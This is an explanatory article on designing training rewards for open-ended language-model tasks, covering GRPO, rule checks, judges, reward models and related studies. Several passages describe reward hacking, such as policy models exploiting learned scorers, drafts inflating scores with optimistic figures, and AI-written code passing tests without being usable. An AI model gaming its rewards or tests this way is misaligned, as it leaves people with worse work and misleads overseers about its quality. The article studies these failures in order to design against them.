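# Reward design for open-ended work that no rule can check

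## How a reward trains a model, and what makes a task non-verifiable

Reward design is the work of deciding how to score what a model produces during training. It is part of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a model makes an attempt, the attempt receives a number called the reward, and training changes the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning late in training, after a model has been trained on a large amount of text and can follow instructions. It has brought large gains in mathematics and programming.

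In those two subjects, a program can often tell whether an answer is right. Much of what people ask of language models can't be checked this way. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use is open-ended generation, such as creative writing, advice and explanation. System designs and policy drafts raise the same difficulty. Training on such work still requires a number for every attempt, and how developers produce that number determines what the model learns.

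### How scores change a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it assigns a probability to every possible choice and draws one, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Training uses this variation. The model being trained, called the policy model because a "policy" is a rule for picking actions, writes several complete outputs for one prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each output a number. An update then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the tokens of the better outputs more likely and those of the worse outputs less likely. The updated model writes the next batch, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

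"Better" needs a point of comparison. As Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, points out, a score of 0.7 could be a triumph on a very hard question or a fumble on an easy one. A widely used older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict what the policy model will probably score on each prompt. That network is usually about as large as the policy model itself, so it costs a lot of memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network and compares each output with the average of its own group. All outputs in a group answer the same prompt, so the difficulty of the prompt cancels out. The result of the comparison is the output's advantage:

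A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the output's score, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all scores in the group. Suppose the prompt is a request for the architecture of a payments system, and the policy model writes four drafts that score 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.187. The table shows the four advantages and what happens if the grader makes one mistake.

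| Draft | Score | Advantage | Score with one error | Advantage with one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −1.07 | 0.4 | −1.43 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.53 | 0.8 | +0.65 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 0.9 | +1.60 | 0.9 | +1.17 |

With the correct scores, the update pushes the model toward draft 4 and away from drafts 1 and 2. Draft 3 has no influence because its score equals the average.

Only the differences between scores affect the update. If the grader had scored all four drafts 0.1 too high, every advantage would stay the same and the model would learn the same thing. An error that favors one draft does change what the model learns. In the right half of the table, the grader credits draft 2 with a recovery plan that the draft mentions but never describes, which raises its score from 0.5 to 0.8. The update now makes draft 2 more likely instead of less likely. It also makes draft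 3 less likely, even though the grader scored that draft correctly, because the average has risen above its score.

Dividing by the standard deviation hides how far apart the scores were. Scores of 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.65 produce the same four advantages as the original scores, although the gaps are ten times smaller. When the drafts in a group are nearly equal in quality, a slight inconsistency in grading can therefore affect the update as strongly as a real difference would. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases, noting that a lower deviation means a higher advantage. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Motwani and colleagues use, subtracts the mean but skips the division. If all scores in a group are identical, every advantage is zero under either version and the group contributes nothing to the update.

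The advantage, A, scales each output's contribution to the update. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the model moves along the average of A · ∇ log π(a | q), where π(a | q) is the probability that the policy model assigns to output a for prompt q, and ∇ log π is the direction in weight space that raises this probability. The model moves in that direction when A is positive and the opposite way when A is negative. GRPO also limits the movement. For each token, it divides the new probability by the one the model had when it wrote the output. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 (typically about 20% either way, according to Verma), moving it further in the rewarded direction brings no further gain in the training objective. A separate penalty grows as the policy model drifts from an earlier copy of itself.

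When the finished output gets a single score, every token in it gets the same advantage. Suppose a draft has a strong section on databases and a muddled one on recovery. If its score beats the group average, training reinforces both sections, along with any reasoning the model wrote before the draft.

### Rewards that a program can check

The simplest way to get a trustworthy score is to let a program compute it. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for training language models, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The policy model receives a fixed reward if a program confirms that its answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with a known final answer and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the smaller of the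 two models in the main comparison improved from 84.3% to 87.6%. In a side experiment, adding scores from a learned model to the program's score made the GSM8K results worse and the averages noisier.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported much larger gains. Its model R1-Zero received one reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for placing its reasoning between the required markers. Neither reward depended on how the model reasoned. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

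One reason to grade with a program is the number of outputs. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 outputs each, so the 10,400-step run produced about 5.3 million outputs to grade. That is too many for human graders to read, but a program can check them easily. The other reason is that persuasive text can't make a program accept a wrong number. DeepSeek-AI didn't use learned scorers for its reasoning tasks because it had observed models exploiting them in large-scale training.

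Checking responses with a program has weaknesses too. *Tulu 3* documents over-optimization on its prompts with constraints, which shows that a model can over-optimize even against a fixed test. A check on the final answer also leaves the reasoning unexamined, and Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that language models can reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. Developers can often accept this in mathematics, because a correct answer is useful in itself. But if a document's value lies in its reasoning, there may be nothing comparable that remains useful when the reasoning is wrong.

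### When no program can decide

In *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026), a mathematics problem has a verifier V(x, y), a function that takes the prompt x and the output y and returns 1 or 0. For a story or a summary, the paper writes the real objective as a quality Q(x, y), for which no verifier exists. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes success in open-ended work as ambiguous and multidimensional, and notes that quite different outputs can all be valid. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) lists factuality, completeness and organization among the dimensions. An output can improve on one of these while getting worse on another, and the task rarely specifies how to weigh them against each other.

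A task is non-verifiable when no rule-based checker, meaning a program that scores an output by a fixed test, can determine whether the output is good. A program may still be able to check parts of such a task. A task can be verifiable even without an answer key. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) trains models on optimization problems without needing a known best solution. A program checks that each candidate solution obeys the constraints, measures how well it does, and ranks the candidates against each other. For example, nobody may know the shortest delivery route, but a program can confirm that a proposed route visits every address and add up the kilometers.

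For these tasks, developers replace the program with a reward model, any learned model that scores outputs during training. Some reward models return only a number, while others also write reasons. A judge is a reward model that is itself a language model, prompted or trained to grade (some papers call it a verifier), and the reasons it writes are its rationale. Judges often work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one task. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge marks each criterion as met or not met and the weights of the met criteria determine the score.

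A language model may be able to grade work that it can't reliably produce. The usual explanation is that recognizing a good text is easier than writing one, and Motwani and colleagues tested this on short fiction. They had a small model write several stories for a prompt, compare them in pairs and select the one it judged best. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, then compared the selected stories with ones the small model had written in a single try. It preferred the selected stories more than half the time, even when the small model had only two to choose from, and the margin grew with the number of candidates.

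That result weakens a warning in *From RLVR to RLSVR* that an approximate evaluator limits the policy model to the evaluator's own competence. The competence that matters is the ability to tell better work from worse, and a judge may be better at that than its own writing suggests. The limit still exists, because once the judge can no longer tell which of two drafts is better, any difference in their scores comes from its biases or from chance.

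The score that the judge gives during training is called the training score, and the policy model changes in whatever way raises it. To find out whether the work also improves, developers need a reference score, which comes from stronger judges or experts and is not used to update the model. The reference score can also be wrong, because strong judges and experts make mistakes.

Reward hacking occurs when the training score rises while real quality stays flat or falls. It requires no intent, because the update reinforces any feature that goes along with high scores, including features that raise the score without improving the work. When DeepSeek-AI trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept climbing while the policy model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. This evidence is somewhat indirect, because Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness, and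 the drop might partly reflect a skill that faded for lack of practice. In response, the company limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning.

The fiction experiments of Motwani and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison, since both scores concern the quality of the stories. Under a fixed rubric, the training score rose steadily almost to its maximum. The reference score was the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's story to the original model's, and it did not improve consistently.

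### Two tasks without an answer key

Suppose a company asks for the architecture of a payments system. The system must answer card requests within a fraction of a second at the busiest hour (latency), stay within a monthly budget (cost), and resume after losing a data center without dropping a payment or charging anyone twice (recovery). These requirements conflict. If the system waits for a second data center to confirm each payment before replying, no payments are lost when one center fails, but every customer waits longer and the company pays for two sites. A good design is one that the company's staff can operate and that, once built, meets all three requirements under real traffic and handles failures the request didn't mention.

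Nobody can look up whether a proposed design is good, because the system does not exist yet and designs that worked elsewhere did so under different traffic, budgets and staff. Several incompatible designs might all be good. Training a language model requires a score within minutes, but evidence of whether a design is good arrives months later, after the company has built it. Even then, the company will never learn how the other designs would have done.

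Another example is drafting a rule on short-term rentals for a city council. The council wants to keep apartments available to long-term tenants and reduce noise complaints, without punishing residents who rent out a spare room to cover their costs. A good draft defines its terms so that owners can't easily evade them, stays within the city's legal powers, and sets duties that the city's few inspectors can enforce. Above all, it has the intended effect on housing.

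That effect depends on how owners, booking platforms and inspectors respond, which may take years to show. Even then, no one can observe the same city without the rule, so people will dispute how much of any change in rents the rule caused. The rental rule also involves a disagreement over values that the payments system mostly avoids. Engineers who disagree about an architecture could in principle build both versions and measure them. A tenant and a homeowner might agree on every forecast for the rental rule and still disagree about whether it is a good one, because they weigh affordable rents against an owner's freedom differently. Any single score for the draft depends on how those two are weighed, whether or not its designers realize they have chosen a weighting.

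## Separating what a rule can check from what it cannot

A program can settle many smaller questions about the payments architecture and the rental rule, though it can't decide whether either is good. Each question it settles is one fewer that the judge can get wrong. It is hard to tell which questions a program can settle, because a test often seems to check more than it does.

### What a program can test in the two drafts

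Suppose the company wants its payments architecture as a written explanation with a diagram in PlantUML, a text notation that software turns into boxes and arrows. A program can confirm that the diagram parses, that every required component appears (a card gateway, a fraud check, a ledger, a second data center), and that each is connected to at least one other. If the draft allots 40 milliseconds to the network, 60 to the fraud check and 120 to recording the payment in the ledger, the program can also add these up and compare the total of 220 with a limit of 300.

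That total is only as accurate as the figures in it, and the policy model made them up. A draft that allots 20 milliseconds to the ledger passes more easily than one that allots a realistic 120, so a reward for low totals favors optimistic drafts. A rule can't check whether the ledger could record a payment that fast at the busiest hour, because the system doesn't exist yet. Adding up the figures also can't show whether the design makes a sound trade-off between speed and safety.

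For the rental rule, a program can look up each cited statute in a legal database, flag references to sections that don't exist, and find places where the draft replaces a defined term with a different word. It can't tell whether a statute gives the city the power the draft claims, whether the definition of "primary residence" leaves a loophole, or whether the rule will keep apartments available to long-term tenants.

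Skipping simple checks can have serious consequences. In April 2026, South Africa's communications minister withdrew a draft national AI policy because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). *A government used AI to write its AI regulations* (Maruccia, 2026) reports that at least six of the 67 academic papers cited in the draft did not exist. A program could have looked up all 67 in minutes. *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (ITWeb, 2026) reports that the cabinet had approved the draft, that the department suspended two officials, and that the target for publishing a revised version slipped to January 2027.

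The same lookup would not flag a real paper cited for something it doesn't show. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) covers a case with both faults. A US court told the federal health department to stop citing fake studies in its grant solicitations and to stop misinterpreting others. A program can catch the fake studies, but a person or a judge model has to read a study and compare it with the claim to catch a misinterpretation.

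### Why rules run out

A rule needs something fixed to compare an output with, and open-ended tasks usually have many good outputs. California's housing law is an example. Since 1969 it has required cities and counties to plan for the housing needs of people at all income levels. Its requirements are broad because they have to suit very different places (California State Auditor, 2026). The California Department of Housing and Community Development decides whether a plan complies, but it can't dictate how a city should comply. Its *Housing Element Completeness Checklist* (2021) lists what a plan must contain. Cities can use the checklist to make sure they have left nothing out, but completing it "is not an indication of statutory compliance".

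Rules can't settle conflicts between requirements. A program can enforce limits on a payments system's cost and response time, but many designs will satisfy both, and which is best depends on how much extra cost or delay the company would accept to avoid losing one payment. Once someone has chosen those amounts, a program can use them to compare designs, but it can't check whether they were the right amounts.

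Rules that inspect parts one at a time miss faults that arise only when the parts are combined. A payments system can sensibly retry a request that has timed out, and a card gateway normally charges the customer for each request it receives. Without a way to recognize repeated requests, the combined system charges some customers twice. The rental rule has the same weakness if one section exempts residents and another defines a resident as anyone who registers an address. Each section is fine by itself, but together they exempt every investor who registers an address.

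Finally, no program that reads a draft during training can measure effects that appear only months or years later.

### R2ABench: a layered test of software architecture

*Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2ABench, a benchmark that helps show how far structural checks get in practice. It contains 68 software projects, 17 from graduate courses and 51 from GitHub. For each project, a model receives a structured list of requirements and must produce an architecture diagram in PlantUML. The benchmark also includes a reference diagram for each project, which two annotators checked against the original. Li and colleagues ran four language models, each prompted directly and inside three agent frameworks (software that lets a model work in several steps), for a total of 16 configurations and 1,088 diagrams.

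The evaluation has three layers:

- The syntax layer tests whether the diagram renders and parses into a graph of components and connections. Of the 1,088 diagrams, 866 passed.
- The structure layer compares that graph with the reference. It measures what share of the reference components the model found, what share of the model's components have a counterpart in the reference, and how well the connections match.
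- The meaning layer uses a judge, GPT-5.4-mini, to rate each diagram from 1 to 5 on completeness, faithfulness to the evidence, architectural soundness, traceability to requirements, and readability. The judge also decides which requirements the diagram covers.

The structure layer uses a model as well as rules. Two diagrams can give the same component different names, or one diagram can split a component into several, so GPT-5.4-mini first matches the components and a program then computes the scores.

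Models found components far more reliably than they connected them. Average coverage of the reference components ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 across configurations, but no configuration exceeded an F1 of 0.176 for connections. F1 combines the share of the model's connections that are correct with the share of the reference connections that it found, and equals 1 for a perfect match.

Part of that low score comes from the reference. Li and colleagues examined 233 of the missing connections by hand and found that 28% could not be derived from the requirements. Counting only the connections that followed directly from the requirements raised the overall F1 to just 0.11, so the models do have trouble with relations. But the measure also marks any connection that is not in the reference as wrong, even though Li and colleagues accept that two differently structured diagrams can both be reasonable.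 A policy model trained on this score would therefore learn to imitate one team's diagram.

The configuration with the best structural scores was not the one that the judge preferred:

| Measure | GPT-5, prompted directly | Qwen3-Coder with OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams that parse | 90% | 54% |
| Model's components found in the reference | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Connections (F1) | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Completeness | 3.87 | 2.97 |
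| Faithfulness | 2.72 | 2.14 |
| Architectural soundness | 3.39 | 2.84 |
| Traceability | 2.57 | 1.86 |
| Readability | 3.89 | 3.95 |

A design can match the reference's structure closely and still not do what the client asked for. When Qwen3-Coder's diagrams parsed, they resembled the references more closely, but they scored lower on every measure in the meaning layer except readability. (According to the paper's text, they scored lower on all five measures, but its table shows them slightly ahead on readability.) Across all configurations combined, the judge found that the diagrams covered 67% to 70% of the requirements. For the requirements that matter most to the architecture, coverage was 49% on the course projects and 58% on the GitHub projects.

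One of the paper's illustrations resembles the payments example. The requirements include an external payment gateway and reliable payment calls. A faithful diagram would include the gateway and meet the reliability requirement with mechanisms such as timeouts and retries. The faulty diagram has a plausible structure, but it leaves out the payment requirement, reduces reliability to a vague label and adds fashionable infrastructure that nobody requested.

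The meaning scores come from a judge, so they need checking too. Three human reviewers scored 272 of the diagrams. About 73% of the judge's scores fell within one point of theirs, with an average error of 0.53 points. This average error is about as large as the gap in architectural soundness between the two configurations in the table. Averaging over dozens of diagrams removes much of the random error, but it wouldn't remove any bias toward models from the judge's own family, which includes GPT-5. The finding that structure and meaning diverge seems more reliable than the exact ranking.

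Another option is to change the task so that it has an answer key. *SAKE* (Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam, 2026) has 2,154 multiple-choice questions on software architecture, each with one correct answer, so a program can grade them perfectly. The questions test whether a model knows the established patterns and can apply them, but *SAKE* states that they don't measure the quality of open-ended design decisions on a concrete system.

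### Is all policy drafting "wicked"?

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, 1973) is the classic account of why solutions to public policy problems are hard to test. It describes "wicked" problems, which have ten properties. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no rule that tells the planner when to stop working on it. Its solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and there is no immediate or ultimate test of them. There may be no clear set of possible solutions. The problem is essentially unique, has several competing explanations, and may be a symptom of another problem. Attempts to solve it can have irreversible effects, and the planner has no right to be wrong.

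Much of this fits the rental rule. Tenants may see a housing shortage where owners see an attack on their property, and the two descriptions call for different rules. Other parts fit less well, because the council can learn from cities that have tried something similar and can repeal the rule, though repeal won't bring back tenants who have moved away.

Such partial fits seem to be normal. *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* surveyed policy experts and found few problems, if any, that they thought had all the attributes. Newman and Head, in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, argue that even problems that look technical can show wicked tendencies. *Problematizing ‘wickedness’* rejects the concept and argues that policy researchers had better ways to describe public problems before 1973.

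The individual attributes are more useful than the label for designing a reward, and according to the survey, they also still help in understanding problems. A research brief from ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, warns against treating all wicked problems alike, since they differ in degree. *After half a century of 'wicked' policy problems* (Head, 2022) says that governments can sometimes settle administrative and technical issues quickly, when people agree on the evidence and their values barely conflict. An amendment that moves a filing deadline or raises a fee by the official inflation rate is policy drafting too, and a program can check nearly all of it.

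Most drafts mix the two kinds of provision. The rental rule might require owners to display a registration number and also cap the number of nights they can rent. The registration requirement is a matter of wording and format, but people will argue about the cap for years. So it works better to ask whether each provision is a wicked problem than to ask whether the whole document is.

### Code that passes its tests

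Rules should work best for software, because a program can run the code. In March 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how much software tests leave out. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects that grades each fix by running tests. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from three of those projects, including 265 that had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

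The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68%. Some rejections therefore reflect the reviewer rather than the code. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. After the correction, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below the benchmark's scores.

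Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem, even though every test had passed. METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models.

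A smaller study from August 2025, METR's *Research Update*, gives more detail on what tests miss. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks and passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none of them ready to use. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. Of those four, three had formatting or typing errors, three had inadequate documentation, and all lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that fixing a change that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours.

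These faults need different remedies. Standard programs detect formatting and typing errors, so a developer can add another check if they slip through. But it is hard to write a test for whether documentation is any good, because it is ordinary prose. When rules let bad work through, it is worth finding out whether the missing rule is impossible to write or just hasn't been written yet.

### What happens when a model trains on rules alone

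The studies above used rules to evaluate finished work. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used rules as training rewards and compared the results with those from a reward model. The researchers trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same method and 5,000 prompts per run. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers (the "web" prompts), or open-ended chat requests. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known one. For the web questions, a small language model made that comparison, so this reward wasn't purely rule-based. The alternative in each case was a reward model trained on human preferences, which was never given a reference answer.

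AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure open-ended quality. In both, a judge compares the trained model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the trained model wins. MATH500 measures accuracy in mathematics.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Rule | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
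| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Answer comparison | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on correct answers greatly improved open-ended quality over the untrained model, but quality leveled off well below the level reached with the reward model on chat prompts. More data of the same kind didn't help. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained with the answer comparison on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3 and 65.0. The gap was at least as large when Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model twice the size.

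The rule only partly explains the low scores. On mathematics prompts, replacing it with the reward model added just 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. The large gains came from combining the reward model with open-ended prompts. No run could combine a rule with chat prompts, because chat requests have no correct answer to compare a response with, so a developer who insists on checkable answers can't train on them.

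The reward model and the judge may also favor the same kinds of answers. Yin and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, grade three of the models again. It gave the chat-trained model a much lower score on AlpacaEval, 21.9 instead of 61.2, but still scored it well above the two models trained on correct answers (8.9 and 11.4). The chat-trained model also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. None of these results measure whether people found the answers more useful, and chat requests are much shorter and simpler than a system design task.

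### What rules are still good for

Rules take the least compute of any part of a reward, which matters when a run produces millions of outputs. Anyone can read a rule, see why a draft failed it, and get the same result by running it again. If the policy model finds a way around a rule, a developer can usually find the flaw and fix it.

In R2ABench, for example, DeepSeek V3.2 with one of the agent frameworks covered 84% of the reference components, among the best results, but 56% of the components in its diagrams weren't connected to anything. A check that only looks for required components would reward such diagrams. Adding a rule that every component must have a connection would catch the problem.

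Rules also work well as gates, meaning tests that a draft must pass before the judge's score counts. METR's maintainers looked at a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. The sample is small, but it suggests that failing the tests was strong evidence against a change, while passing them was only weak evidence for it. A gate fits this evidence because it rejects drafts that fail and gives no credit for passing. If the developer instead adds points for passing, a draft with a diagram that doesn't parse can still score well if its explanation persuades the judge.

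A gate should also be one the policy model already passes some of the time, because if every draft in a group fails, the scores are identical and provide no training signal.

Where answers can be checked, training with a rule can still teach a model something that training with a reward model doesn't. On the AIME competition problems, the hardest in the study by Yin and colleagues, the model trained with the mathematics rule scored 14.3 and the chat-trained model scored 11.7. Training with the rule first and the reward model second raised the AIME score to 14.7 and the Arena-Hard score to 80.3, although the AlpacaEval score fell to 48.8.

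### Sorting the requirements

Before choosing a judge or writing its criteria, a developer can sort a task's requirements into those a rule will check, those a judge will score, and unscorable ones, which no score available during training can settle.

1. Split each requirement until every piece makes a single claim. "The system recovers from losing a data center" contains at least three: the design has a second data center, the recovery steps are sound, and the finished system will survive a real failure.
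2. For each piece, ask whether a program could decide it from the draft and fixed data such as a legal database. If so, write the check.
3. Try to break the check. Write a bad draft that passes it and a good draft that fails it. If good drafts fail, loosen the check or drop it. If bad drafts pass, keep it as a gate and write down what it misses as a new piece to sort.
4. Give the remaining pieces to several experts, along with a few sample drafts, and have them grade independently. If they mostly agree, the piece can go to a judge. If they don't, rewrite it more precisely and try again.
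5. Look at why the experts still disagree about whatever is left. If they are guessing about the future, the piece is unscorable. If they weigh values differently, someone with the authority to choose, such as the company or the council, can set the weighting. The judge can then grade against that decision. Without one, the piece is unscorable too.

Applied to the two examples, the procedure splits single requirements across all three groups:

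| Requirement | Rule-checked | Judged | Unscorable during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of the payments system | The diagram includes a connected second data center | The retry steps can't charge a customer twice | The finished system survives the failures it actually meets |
| Cost of the payments system | The listed items add up to less than the budget | The list leaves out no major expense | The bill after two years of growth |
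| Legal basis of the rental rule | Every cited statute exists | The statutes give the city the powers it uses | A court upholds the rule |
| Effect of the rental rule on housing | The draft states a cap on nights and a penalty | Owners can't easily evade the definitions | More apartments go to long-term tenants |

An unscorable piece can sometimes become scorable with more evidence. For example, a simulation or a load test of a prototype could give a judge evidence about recovery that the text lacks. Asking the judge whether the draft explains how the rule will affect housing is easier than scoring the effect, but it tests a different requirement. That explanation may be worth rewarding, but the developer should record it as a separate requirement. Otherwise a convincing explanation will earn the credit meant for the effect.

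## Choosing what produces the score

No rule can decide some of a task's requirements, but experts mostly agree on them, such as whether a recovery plan is sound or a definition leaves a loophole. Training still needs a score for these requirements. A developer can get one from a reward model trained on people's preferences, from a judge, or by comparing the answer with a reference answer, which is an existing good answer to the same prompt. The developer can also change the task into one with a checkable answer.

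### A reward model trained on human preferences

The classic option is a scalar reward model, which returns only a number. To collect its training data, developers show people two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry model connects those choices to scores. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

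Suppose the reward model scores one payments architecture 2.0 and another 1.2. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that an engineer prefers the first is about 0.69. Training minimizes the loss −log P(preferred output over rejected output), which is 0.37 if the engineer preferred the first and 1.17 if the engineer preferred the second. In the second case, the update narrows the gap or reverses it.

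The formula contains only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A score of 2.0 means only that a draft should beat one with 1.2, not that it is acceptable. The gap also doesn't show why people disagree. If 69 of 100 people prefer one version of the rental rule, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.8, whether the other 31 read carelessly or care more about owners' freedom.

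Scoring takes little compute once the reward model exists, since it needs only one pass through a network and no written reasoning. The labels are the main expense. Results depend heavily on which reward model a developer picks. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small policy model, on 1,000 chat prompts. With Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model, its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 39.2% to 47.2%, but its creative writing score on Arena-Hard rose only from 6.9 to 8.4. With Athene, the creative writing score reached 15.8, but the AlpacaEval win rate reached only 42.6%. When they used Athene on mathematics prompts instead, average accuracy fell from 35.2% to 29.8%.

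Reward models typically make errors on unfamiliar text. Pan and colleagues point out that the policy model's outputs move away from the reward model's training data during training, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Even a small rewording produces a sequence that probably wasn't in that data, which helps explain why the scores can shift when a text's content stays the same.

### A judge that grades one draft at a time

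A developer without preference data can prompt a judge instead. In pointwise judging, the judge grades each draft separately, and training uses the grade but not the rationale.

Grades on a short scale produce many ties, and tied drafts give the policy model nothing to learn from. A developer can get a finer score from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the possible grades:

expected score = Σ k · P(k)

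Here k runs over the grades and P(k) is the probability of each. Suppose a judge grades two recovery plans from 1 to 5:

| Plan | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely grade | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.7 |

The plans tie on the most likely grade, but plan A has the higher expected score because the judge is less certain about plan B. The expected score is less useful if the judge writes a long rationale first, because by the end the judge usually puts almost all the probability on one grade. The developer can then sample several rationales and average their grades, which takes several times as much compute. Averaging also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not match how the judge uses the scale.

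Pointwise judging needs one judgment per draft, and the judge must generate a rationale for each. Whitehouse and colleagues tested it on chat prompts, using an untrained copy of the policy model as the judge. It raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 39.2% to 46.2%, but the score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard fell from 6.4 to 5.3.

The judge scores each response without seeing the alternatives, so it has to rely on its own standard for a 4. It may give both a vague plan and a precise one a 4 just because neither contains an obvious mistake.

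### A judge that compares drafts in pairs

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two drafts at once. Whitehouse and colleagues had the judge score each draft from 0 to 10, then averaged each draft's scores over all its comparisons. Judges tend to favor a draft because of its position in the pair, so the judge read every pair in both orders.

Comparing every draft with every other takes many more judgments as the group grows. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n drafts, so eight drafts make 28 pairs and sixteen make 120. Doubling the group roughly quadruples the work. Each DeepSeek-R1 training step has 32 questions with 16 outputs each, so scoring the outputs one at a time would take 512 judgments per step. Judging every pair of outputs for the same question in both orders would take 7,680.

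One way to save is to pick a draft at random and compare all the others with it, which takes only 2(n − 1) judgments. Whitehouse and colleagues tested this shortcut along with full pairwise judging and groups of three:

| Judging method, with 8 drafts | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Each draft alone (8) | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
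| All against one random draft (7 pairs) | 42.8 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| Every pair (28 pairs) | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Every group of three (56 groups) | 48.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Full pairwise judging beat pointwise judging on all three measures. The shortcut had mixed results and did worse than pointwise judging on AlpacaEval. Larger groups helped only on hard prompts. The Arena-Hard scores have error margins of around one point, so the small differences in those columns mean little.

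A comparison also can't reveal that every draft is bad. If all eight payments designs charge customers twice, the judge will still prefer some of them, and training will reinforce whatever those have in common. Gates or pointwise criteria have to catch a fault that the whole group shares.

### Training the judge on the policy model's own outputs

The judge in those chat experiments was a prompted model with no special training. Whitehouse and colleagues mainly propose a method called RLLM, which trains the judge with reinforcement learning before using it. They first had the policy model answer each of a set of mathematics problems 16 times, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked each answer correct or incorrect. From these they built a balanced set of 18,774 examples. They then trained Qwen3-32B on these examples to write a rationale and a verdict, with a reward of 1 when the verdict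 matched the stronger model's label. The trained judge then scored the policy model on 3,000 problems whose answers, such as complicated formulas, are hard for a program to compare.

| What produced the score | Average accuracy on five mathematics contests |
|---|---|
| (before training) | 35.2 |
| Rule-based checker with reference answers | 35.7 |
| Best of three scalar reward models | 36.1 |
| Untrained judge, same model as the policy model | 38.8 |
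| Untrained judge, Qwen3-32B | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B judge trained on other models' answers | 40.4 to 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B judge trained on the policy model's answers | 43.4 |

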